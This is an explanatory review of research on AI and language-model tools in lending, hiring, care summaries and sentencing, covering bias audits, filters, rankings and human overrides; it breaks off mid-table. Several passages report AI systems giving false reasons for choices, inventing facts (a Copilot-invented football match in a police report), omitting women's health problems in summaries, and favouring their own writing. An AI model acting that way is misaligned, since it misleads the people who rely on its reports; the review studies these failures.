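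Three of the four models refused the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the versions with a White neighbourhood. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made almost the same decisions for both versions but gave different reasons. For refused applicants from the same Hispanic areas, it cited "other" as the reason 51.3% of the time, against 7.7% when the neighbourhood was White.

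The reasons a model gives matter because an underwriter reads them before deciding. In several comparisons, a model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for minority areas, although the prompt contained no such information. If a language model put such a reason in the bakery owner's credit memo, the underwriter might look for a problem that did not exist.

This experiment has important limits. The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents, a much stronger cue than an address. The prompts also left out credit scores, so the models may have given the neighbourhood more weight than they would with a full file. The researchers used a chat format that did not match the models' own, and they did not test large commercial models or human reviewers.

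Two other studies found no such gap in decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), by two Bank of England employees writing in a personal capacity, tested open-weight models on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. Approval rates were the same. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests, but the lending rankings were too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

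| Study | Models | Cue for race | Gap in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Stated race | 8.5 points |
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Name | 1.3 points |
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | City | None detected |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Four small open models | Neighbourhood's minority share | 0.6 to 12.0 points (model averages) |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Open-weight models | Name | None detected |
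| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five current models | Name | None detected |

The cue seems to explain part of the disagreement. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes research by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' responses, and that changing the cue could even reverse the direction of measured bias. The models also differ, and the newest ones did best. It is reasonable to expect a current commercial model to ignore an applicant's name in a simple loan decision, but that is weaker evidence of how it would handle an address, a dialect or forty pages of correspondence.

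A model that makes equal decisions can also still have information about race. Tripathy and Buckmann measured how the models' internal activity differed between Black and White names, and found that the difference grew as the models processed the application. Adding this difference back at certain points flipped nearly all the decisions the researchers were trying to change. The effect was strong in one racial direction and weak in the other, and the stronger direction depended on the model. They could also create a bias by adjusting fewer than 6,000 of a model's internal parameters. This does not mean that an unmodified model discriminates, but a bank that adapts one to its own files should retest it.

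Simple instructions meant to reduce bias have mixed results. In the experiment by Bowen and colleagues, telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest gap by 60%. In the neighbourhood experiment, telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore demographics reduced its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but asking it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A bank can't assume that an instruction that works with one model will work with another.

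### Language models that favour their own writing

Employers increasingly use language models to screen applications, while applicants use them to write applications. A screening model may rate text it generated more highly than other text, which would be a bias unrelated to race or sex.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* with 2,245 human-written résumés from before such tools became common. They had several models write a new summary for each résumé, based on the rest of it. Each model then picked the stronger of two summaries of the same person, its own and the human one.

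After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, the researchers found a self-preference of 67% to 82% in the larger models. Each percentage is the gap between a model's probability of choosing its own summary and its probability of choosing the human one. At 82%, the model would choose its own summary 91 times out of 100, while an unbiased judge would choose it 50 times. Smaller models had weaker preferences, and the smallest had none.

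The researchers asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs, and the models still chose their own summaries in cases where these judges preferred the human-written one, so better writing alone doesn't seem to explain the models' choices. But "self-preference" may be partly a preference for machine-written text in general, since GPT-4o chose summaries by another model, DeepSeek-V3, more often than its own.

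In simulated hiring rounds, applicants who wrote their summaries with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The disadvantage of writing without the model was largest for accountants and salespeople. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text lowered its bias toward its own writing from 82% to 61%, and combining its vote with those of two small models lowered it to 30%.

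The main experiment exaggerates what would happen in most real screening because the models saw only the summaries, while a recruiter's system usually has the whole application. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) came closer to real screening in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. They had eleven models write cover letters for 500 candidates and nine models score them, for a total of 414,000 evaluations.

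When the evaluators also saw the CV, the strongest self-preference was 0.22 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none. By comparison, when the evaluators judged CVs alone, strong candidates scored an average of 2.25 points higher than moderate ones. In the worst combination of models, about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates fell behind weaker ones because of which model wrote their letters.

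That is a much smaller problem than one might expect from the 82% figure, though it still matters to the two people who lose their places. Letters from two small models that applicants can run free on a laptop received the lowest scores, so people who don't pay for a subscription may be at a disadvantage. The study used only AI-written letters, so it does not show how applicants who write their own would fare.

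### Can language models pick the better résumé?

A screening tool could treat every group equally and still choose badly. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the more basic requirement that models choose the better-qualified candidate. They started with 186 job advertisements and generated résumés that met exactly the required qualifications. They then added or removed one, two or three qualifications, so that they knew which résumé in each pair was better without relying on a recruiter's opinion. The models could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

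When the candidates differed by one qualification, the nine models chose the better one between 44% and 93% of the time. When they differed by three, the range was 73% to 99%. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, averaging 96% overall. Most failures were refusals to choose, which do little damage if a recruiter then reads both résumés, but more if the software forces a choice or puts undecided cases at the bottom of a list. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose the worse candidate in most of its errors.

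Most of the models picked a winner in more than 10% of the pairs of equally qualified candidates, though the only differences were wording and signs of race or sex. Some gave a false reason for the choice, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. A recruiter would have to compare the documents to find out that the reason was wrong.

When the researchers forced the models to choose, many selected White men least often, the reverse of the bias found in some earlier work. GPT-5 showed negligible differences. Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested newer models, found that being first on the list had about as large an effect as any demographic factor they measured. An employer can easily correct for this order effect by shuffling the list and running the comparison several times.

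These results support using good models to check whether applicants meet stated requirements, but they don't show that the models can predict who will do the job well, which depends on whether those requirements are the right ones. Performance also fell by about 9 points on average when Castleman and colleagues used real résumés. They tested models from 2025 or earlier. Larger, newer models generally did better, so current ones may make fewer mistakes.

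### Are the models better than the people they assist?

The strongest defence of decision support is that people make worse mistakes without it. If the allegations against Earnest are true, two applicants with similar finances could get different answers depending on who read their files. A conventional scoring formula gives the same file the same score every time, and a lender can test it on thousands of cases before using it.

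Mortgage lending offers some of the best evidence for this view. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical White borrowers, even at the same bank and with the same loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. Lenders that automate may differ in other ways, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithms generally make lending less fair.

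*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* compared American lenders' decisions with the recommendations of government underwriting systems that are not given applicants' race. Differences in credit scores, debt and other risk factors explained most of the gap in refusals between racial groups, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. Risk factors that the researchers could not observe directly explained at least some of the remainder. A neutral model that removed lenders' own bias would therefore have a fairly small effect on average. The automated systems also approved minority applicants less often. The comparison with human lenders can't show whether that is an error, because the answer depends on how well the risk factors measure each group's ability to repay.

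The case for language models is weaker so far. Bowen and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo suggest interest rates for 1,000 approved loans without telling it the borrowers' race. GPT-4 Turbo's rates predicted which borrowers later fell behind on their payments better than the lenders' actual rates did, and showed no significant racial gap after accounting for credit risk. But the suggested rates added no detectable information once the analysis included borrowers' credit scores.

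## What the system leaves out before a person looks

An underwriter who sees a default risk of 9% can disagree with it, but she has no chance to question a system that removed the file before it reached her, or a summary that left out the fact she needed. Filters, rankings and summaries all influence decisions this way, often without recommending anything.

### Filters

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. An analyst turns each vacancy into keywords and filters, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, and picks a shortlist from the results. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. The agency had no record of the keywords, the filters or the candidates that each search left out. TalentClue allowed filtering by sex and age, so an analyst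 could have excluded everyone over 50 from a search without leaving any record of it.

The audit found almost nobody aged 55 or over at any stage, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Older people may not have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data. The agency's records can't show which.

Women made up similar shares of registered candidates (51.5%) and of those hired (49.8%). For full-time jobs, however, analysts shortlisted 9.0% of the women and 11.9% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.76. The data didn't include candidates' qualifications, and the audit could not separate the effect of the platform's filtering from that of the analysts' choices.

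### Which mistakes can a reviewer find?

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a large employer and 100 of them are suitable. A filter passes 100 applications to a recruiter and removes the rest.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to the recruiter | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Removed by the filter | 30 | 870 | 900 |

The filter has made 60 mistakes by accepting 30 unsuitable people and removing 30 suitable ones. A very good recruiter will reject all the unsuitable people on her list, but she can't rescue the suitable people the filter removed, because she never sees their applications. Even a perfect review corrects only half of the mistakes, and it leaves her with 70 good candidates and no sign that anything went wrong.

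One-sided review can also make a worse filter look better. Suppose the recruiter complains about the 30 unsuitable candidates, and the vendor makes the filter stricter. It now passes 50 people, 45 of them suitable. The share of unsuitable candidates on her list has fallen from 30% to 10%, but the filter now removes 55 suitable people instead of 30.

*The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a simulation with 1,000 applicants whose wording often varied. Of the 500 who were qualified, a filter that matched keywords rejected 239, while one that compared meanings rejected 51. But 90% of the people who passed the keyword filter were qualified, compared with 61% of those who passed the other filter. A recruiter who judged the filters by the candidates who passed would probably prefer the keyword filter, even though it rejected more than four times as many qualified people.

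The obvious remedy is to read some of the removed applications. In the example above, one in 30 was removed by mistake, so a random sample of 90 would contain about three suitable people. Three would be enough to reveal a problem but too few to tell whether it affects one group more than another. Recruiters can also search for candidates themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes how recruiters at Jobindex, a recruitment company, can search a database of more than 180,000 CVs after seeing the system's suggestions.

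### Rankings

A ranking keeps every candidate on the list, so a recruiter with enough time could still reach the last name. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) draws on work by Singh and Joachims, who argued that fairness in a ranked list depends on exposure, meaning how much attention a candidate gets because of their position. Counting only who gets selected doesn't measure exposure.

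Suppose a list has ten names on each page, every recruiter reads the first page, and half of those who finish a page read the next one. All the recruiters see the tenth candidate, half see the eleventh, and one in eight sees the thirty-first. Dropping from tenth to eleventh halves a candidate's chance of being seen, even if the two scores differ by far less than the model's margin of error.

The order also affects the evidence about whether the ranking works. Recruiters contact people near the top partly because they are near the top, so a vendor who checks the ranking against recruiters' choices will tend to find that the ranking was right. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), which describes how LinkedIn reordered recruiters' search results to make them fairer, gives this "position bias" as one reason for testing on simulated data.

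One way to reduce the problem is to show recruiters how uncertain the ranking is. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype that can order candidates by expected rank, which is a candidate's average position across the model's range of plausible scores. This produced a noticeably different set of candidates at the top. The prototype also has a second list for the candidates with the most uncertain scores, and recruiters choose how many of them to see. Someone with an unusual career might appear on that list instead of on page four of the main ranking, but this only helps if recruiters read it.

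### Summaries

People can check a summary more easily for invented details than for omissions. If a credit memo mentions a missed payment, the underwriter can look for it in the file. But suppose the bakery owner had attached a letter about the roadworks and the language model had left it out. Every sentence in the memo could be correct, and nothing in it would prompt the underwriter to look for the letter.

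Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether language models summarise the same notes differently for men and women. The study used social workers' descriptions of 617 older people receiving care in a London local authority. Rickman made a second version of each description that changed only the person's gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024, and the other two, BART and T5, were older models included for comparison.

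Gemma showed the largest differences:

| Term in Gemma's summaries | Uses for men | Uses for women |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 15,065 | 14,391 |
| Mental health terms | 3,623 | 3,351 |
| "Unable" | 373 | 276 |
| "Complex" | 167 | 105 |
| "Disabled" | 18 | 1 |

The overall gaps in health terms were modest, about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health, but some pairs of summaries differed a lot. In one pair, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "health complications". In another, the man had a "complex medical history", while the woman was "living alone in a town house".

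Llama 3 showed no significant differences on any of the study's measures, but the two older models showed some. A council using Llama 3 would therefore have avoided a problem that one using Gemma would have had, and neither would have known without a test like this one.

Rickman also searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original notes and found only 18 cases. Gemma's summaries for men and women therefore differed mainly because it left out women's health problems, not because it invented problems for men. A social worker would be unlikely to notice the omissions, because she would read an accurate but vague summary about a real woman and never see the version about a man.

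The study did not test whether women received less care as a result, and a social worker who visits in person may correct a poor first impression. It used notes of up to 500 words and fairly small models that are two years old, so the gap may be larger or smaller with current models and full case files.

### The football match that never happened

Details that an AI system invents are easier to catch than those it leaves out, but only if someone checks. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police advised Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group on a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the group decided that Maccabi supporters should not attend. After widespread criticism, it agreed to reconsider on 24 October and asked the police for a written report.

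The report mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023 that never took place. An interviewee said the match was "an AI hallucination" that came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, according to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary.

The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in the report eight days later. Other AI-generated claims may have had more influence. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary report, found that the police had sent the group a letter on 10 October with questionable claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. Some of those claims came from an AI search.

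AI was not the only source of error. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the 24 October report and linked only the West Ham match to Copilot, though the MPs saw confidential evidence that Copilot had also produced some of the key claims about Amsterdam. The report said 5,000 officers were deployed there, but Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200. The chief constable later described the higher figure as a "professional assumption". Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment of the supporters. If so, officers failed to catch the AI's false claims partly because the claims agreed with what they already believed.

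Several people could have caught the errors. The force's most senior leaders approved the report, but not all of its contents had gone through the intelligence unit, whose commander took no part in preparing it. The Home Affairs Committee said the advisory group then failed to challenge the police enough. Checking a list of West Ham's past fixtures would have shown within a minute whether the match had taken place.

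The chief constable did not know where the information came from either. In December he denied that the match came from an AI search. In January he told MPs that the force did not use AI, then corrected himself in writing. The MPs found that nobody had told him about Copilot before he testified, and they saw evidence that its use was unauthorised. A decision-maker can't be suspicious of AI output if it reaches him as an ordinary police report.

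The errors came to light after someone leaked the report and *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about it. Few loan memos or care summaries get that kind of attention. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, reported that the force had paused its use of Copilot. In August 2026 the IOPC, which investigates police conduct in England and Wales, said it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet reached any findings.

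### Recruiters who felt in control

The use of Copilot in the police case was unauthorised, but many recruiters use generative AI with their employers' encouragement. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States between September and December 2025. Most felt they alone controlled their hiring decisions. They described AI as a help with low-level tasks, but some of those tasks determined which candidates they saw and how they judged those candidates.

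One recruiter used an AI tool for initial screening and called it "basically like a filter". She trusted it enough that she didn't feel she had to double-check whom it removed. Another used an AI agent that approved about 15% of applicants, whom she could send "almost blindly" to interviews. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it. She did control the instructions, but she couldn't tell from that whether the bot rejected the right people.

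Summaries passed from one person to the next in much the same way. A recruiter had an AI tool summarise candidates' interview answers and put the summary in the file for the hiring manager. Full transcripts were available, but he said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to read them.

AI also helped to decide what the recruiters looked for. Google's Gemini transcribed one team's conversations with hiring managers, and AI then helped to turn them into interview questions and scoring rubrics, although the team's recruitment director said that it didn't use AI for "real decisions". Once, his staff missed that the seventh item in a rubric didn't belong there, and the mistake distorted how they ranked candidates. An unsuitable criterion affects every candidate, including those whose applications a person reads in full.

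One recruiter didn't trust AI to screen applicants and still searched for candidates by hand because she got better results that way. Another said ChatGPT had helped her overcome a bias. She had been reluctant to hire someone because a colleague already knew the person, but ChatGPT shortlisted the candidate, who then did well on the take-home tests.

The interviews show how recruiters work and what they believe, but they can't show how much the AI changed their decisions. The researchers contacted 560 people through LinkedIn and interviewed only 19 of them and three others, all of whom had used generative AI in hiring. People uneasy about how they use AI may have been less likely to volunteer.

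### People skim and forget too

Human screening is also one-sided. At the firm in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), human recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and the colleagues who interviewed the remaining 5% never met the others. Care records can cover decades, so social workers can't realistically read them in full. Rickman points to cases in which people came to avoidable harm because staff didn't know about important details in their records. A busy social worker may still learn more from a summary that omits some facts than she would have found on her own.

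The same goes for the filter in the worked example. A recruiter would need more than 33 hours to spend two minutes on each of the 1,000 applications. If she had time to read only the first 200 to arrive, and the suitable people were spread evenly, she would miss 80 suitable people, while the filter missed 30.

Recruiters and automated filters miss different people. A recruiter who stops partway through the pile misses those who applied late, but they may be near the top of the pile at the next employer. A filter that misreads an unusual career will misread it every time. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that when many employers use the same vendor, applicants have to apply widely to be sure that a person considers them.

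A fair comparison would give similar cases to staff with and without the AI tool, and allow both groups only as much time as they have in practice. The people judging the results should not know which method produced them. *Better Together* (2025) describes two hiring experiments that met part of this standard. One randomised which applicants had an AI interview before recruiters reviewed them, and the other randomised whether recruiters saw a report from the AI interview. The hiring managers who later interviewed the shortlisted candidates did not know which group each candidate came from.

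Such an experiment can show which method produces the better shortlist, but the managers meet only the people on it. To compare how many suitable people each method misses, the employer would also have to interview a random sample of the people each method rejected, without telling the managers which candidates those were. For care records, someone with enough time could read each file in full and list the facts that matter. Researchers could then count how many of those facts appear in the AI summary and how many a social worker picks up in the ten minutes she has before a visit. They should report the counts separately for men and women, since the summaries could include more of the facts on average than the social worker picks up and still leave out more about women.

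## When staff follow a recommendation and when they override it

Filters and summaries change what a decision-maker sees. She has more discretion with a recommendation, because she usually has the file and can override the system's advice. Whether that discretion protects the affected person depends on which recommendations she overrides, and for whom.

### Measuring influence

For a decision to select someone, the formula for influence is:

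influence = P(select | recommended) − P(select | not recommended)

The tool's influence is the probability that staff select a candidate it recommended minus the probability that they select one it did not. If recruiters pick 90% of the recommended candidates and 20% of the others, influence is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, or 70 percentage points. An influence of 0 means the recommendation makes no difference, and an influence of 1 means staff always follow it.

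The formula only works if the recommended candidates are similar to the others. Usually they are better, so recruiters would pick more of them even without seeing the recommendations. Suppose the same recruiters, without the tool, would have picked 60% of the candidates it recommends and 35% of the others. Then 25 of the 70 percentage points come from recruiters' own preference for the recommended candidates, and only about 45 come from the tool's influence.

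*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time. However, they might have made most of those decisions without the score.

### How overrides change the gap between groups

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two equally qualified groups, A and B, apply for jobs. A tool recommends 60% of group A and 45% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.75. Recruiters then select 90% of the recommended candidates and 20% of the rest in both groups. The last row of the table shows what happens if they instead select 25% of the candidates not recommended in group A but only 10% of those in group B.

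| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the tool | 600 | 450 | 0.75 |
| Selected, same override rates for both groups | 540 + 80 = 620 | 405 + 110 = 515 | 0.83 |
| Selected, more rescues for group A | 540 + 100 = 640 | 405 + 55 = 460 | 0.72 |

When staff override the tool at the same rates for both groups, the final gap between the groups is always the tool's gap multiplied by influence. Here, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 10.5 (15 × 0.7). The recruiters reduce it by selecting some of the people the tool rejected, more of whom are in group B. They don't have to notice the bias or know who belongs to which group.

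Turning down recommended candidates doesn't have this effect. If recruiters can choose only from the tool's shortlist and turn down the same share of each group, the ratio stays at 0.75 however many people they turn down.

Selective overrides, in the last row, leave a wider gap than following the tool every time. Group B gets 10 more places than the tool would have given it, but group A gets 40 more, so the gap grows from 15 points to 18. A recruiter could produce this result without hostility, for example by recognising the previous employers on group A's CVs and giving those candidates the benefit of the doubt. The overall override rate would not reveal the problem, because it is about 15% when staff treat the groups alike and 13% when they don't.

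When staff override recommendations, they can reduce or increase racial disparities. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research on staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score when deciding which calls about children's welfare to take further. Their judgement narrowed the gap between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. In a study of pretrial detention, by contrast, judges' discretion increased racial disparities.

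### The University of Washington experiment

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a biased tool. They recruited American adults online and analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 of them. In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

Two of the candidates were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Their names and membership of student or cultural organisations signalled their race. A separate group of 40 people had rated the work histories, and the researchers used the histories with the most similar ratings. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. In the remaining scenarios, participants therefore had to choose two candidates from one group and one from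 the other. Half of the 16 jobs were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper.

The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its bias. Participants first chose candidates without advice. They then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order, each time for a new job. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers used rates they had measured in three real language models. Each participant saw only bias that matched common stereotypes or only bias that contradicted them.

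The results for high-status jobs were as follows:

| Advice | How often the tool favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

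Participants showed no significant preference when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices matched it almost exactly. When it was severely biased, the chance of favouring White candidates ranged from 9% to 90%, depending on the direction of the bias. For low-status jobs, the range was 14% to 85%. The candidates were alike and the researchers assigned the advice at random, so these figures measure the advice's influence and not just agreement with it.

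A low opinion of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs after receiving advice severely biased against those candidates. Among participants who called the advice unimportant, severe bias changed decisions by only 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it went against them. Perhaps these participants found the familiar kind of prejudice easier to recognise. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

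The experiment probably exaggerates how much advice would sway a recruiter choosing between unequal candidates. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without picking a worse one, and doing so was a reasonable way to break a tie. They saw only one severely biased list, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. They were paid online participants, not practising recruiters, and all the candidates were men. But in real hiring, candidates close to the cut-off are often about equally good, and a small bias in the advice can decide which of them gets through.

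### Recruiters who corrected part of an imbalance

Evidence from real recruitment in Denmark is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* covers 58,765 jobs that recruiters at Jobindex handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, the recruiters first saw 100 suggested candidates, whom they could consider or ignore before searching the CV database themselves. They contacted about 23 people per job. The researchers calculated an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which recruiters contacted women in the database by the rate for men.

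| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The tool alone (its top suggestions) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who ignored the suggestions | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who considered the suggestions and also searched | 0.854 |
| Of these, candidates contacted from the suggestions | 0.791 |
| Of these, candidates found in later searches | 0.876 |

The recruiters who used both methods produced the most balanced lists, even though Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and sex in the search results. Based on the formula for influence, one possible reason is that these recruiters could contact anyone in a large database, while participants in the Washington experiment had only five CVs to choose from. A woman whom the tool had not suggested therefore still had a reasonable chance of being contacted by the recruiters.

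It isn't clear that seeing the suggestions made the recruiters' choices more balanced, because the recruiters decided when to use them. They often decided based on a job's industry or how difficult it looked, so the jobs where they used the suggestions probably differed from the jobs where they did not. The tool's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710 on the jobs where recruiters considered them and, judging from the overall average, about 0.68 on the others. This difference of 0.03 existed before any recruiter had made a choice, so differences between the jobs could explain most of the apparent benefit of using both methods, which was 0.041. (The paper's text gives the benefit as 0.063, but that is the figure for the later searches alone.) Jobindex could settle the question by hiding the suggestions for a random sample of jobs.

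There is better evidence that recruiters corrected part of the tool's imbalance. On jobs where they considered its suggestions, the ratio rose from 0.710 among the tool's top picks to 0.791 among the people they contacted from its list. Both figures cover the same jobs, so differences between jobs can't explain the rise.

The ratios compare the people contacted with everyone in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the job, so they don't show how much of the remaining gap is unfair. The averages also hide large differences between occupations. Women were less likely than men to be contacted about childcare jobs (0.73), although they made up 64% of the CVs in that field, and more likely to be contacted about executive and board positions (1.39). Jobindex doesn't know which candidates the employers hired.

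### Do people override the right recommendations?

Overrides can make a list more balanced without making it more accurate. When a decision has only two possible answers, an override is correct only if the tool was wrong, so overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them correct a mistake. This is difficult with a good tool, because someone who overrides an 85% accurate tool at random will be wrong in 85% of those overrides.

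For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. One group of recruiters worked without AI, and the others had an AI tool that was 75%, 85% or 100% accurate. They knew how accurate their tool was, practised with it on eight applications, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate judgements.

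Dell'Acqua theorized that a better tool can make people less careful. Suppose a recruiter checks an application only when the tool's confidence is below 90%. A weak tool's confidence is rarely that high, so she checks nearly every application. A better tool's confidence is often 95%, so she accepts those recommendations without checking and misses the one in twenty that is wrong. If her checks always find the right answer, as the mathematical model assumes for simplicity, she can make more mistakes with the better tool.

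Consistent with the theory, recruiters with the 75% tool spent longer on each application, opened more of the information and followed the tool less often than those with the 85% tool. They were also significantly more accurate on a measure that accounted for their confidence, but the difference in the number of correct decisions was not significant.

However, the recruiters' checks were far from perfect. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimated from Dell’Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without a tool, 75.4% with the 75%-accurate tool and 74.4% with the 85%-accurate tool. The 85%-accurate tool would therefore have scored about 11 percentage points higher alone than the recruiters did with it. A recruiter who reversed 15% of its recommendations at random would have scored 74.5%, almost the same as the real recruiters.

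On these figures, recruiters with the better tool lost more accuracy by overriding good advice than by accepting bad advice. Experienced recruiters were more likely to rely on their own judgement, and they did worse than inexperienced ones with both the 85% tool and the perfect one. Collins also doubts that the small difference between the two imperfect tools would replicate. The instructions described the better tool more favourably, so recruiters may have been less careful because of the wording rather than the tool's accuracy.

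Recruiters had little to add in this task because they could not interview anyone and only maths mattered. Managers who meet applicants might have information that a tool lacks. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) examined this in 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst, and 445 managers could follow or override the ratings. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, testing increased the average time new workers stayed by about 15%. This mattered to the firms because they paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days.

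Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, which suggests that they weren't making exceptions only when they knew something useful. Where the researchers had data on output per hour, they found no sign that these workers made up for leaving sooner by being more productive.

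The study's main weakness is that the records don't include job offers. If a manager's green applicants all turned her down and she hired a yellow one, she would appear to have made an exception. Some managers may also have had unusually weak green applicants. The researchers tried to account for both problems, but they did not randomly give some managers more freedom than others. The result is also an average, so some of the exceptions may have been good.

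### Judges with a different goal

Some overrides look like mistakes only because the decision-maker's goals differ from those the tool was designed for. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied courts in Virginia, which in the early 2000s began using a score for offenders' risk of reoffending. Nonviolent offenders who scored below a cut-off were recommended for a sentence without prison or jail, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

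In a longer 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so the comparison measures the recommendation's influence. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. This influence is much smaller than in the Washington experiment, although the estimate applies only to cases near the cut-off. Judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to avoid prison or jail.

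Judges were especially lenient with young defendants, who were more likely to reoffend and had higher scores. The courts' use of the score raised young people's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older people. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. A prediction of reoffending doesn't measure blame, so this leniency would count as a mistake in a test of accuracy.

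Other overrides are harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores, much as the recruiters rescued more candidates from group A. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts it influenced most. They grew partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges treated the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

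Requiring judges to follow the score would have removed both kinds of leniency. In the 2024 version's simulations, strict compliance reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. The actual system, which let judges override the score, did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

### Why people follow too much, too little or unequally

A high acceptance rate can reflect well-founded trust in a good tool. Staff accepting wrong advice nearly as often as right advice is a better sign of automation bias, which means accepting output without enough checking.

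Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*. Online participants read eight short professional biographies and picked the four people who worked in a particular occupation, such as surgeons among other physicians. Some received advice from a simple model based on individual words and others from a neural network, but the screen looked the same.

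| Picking out the surgeons | Simple model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
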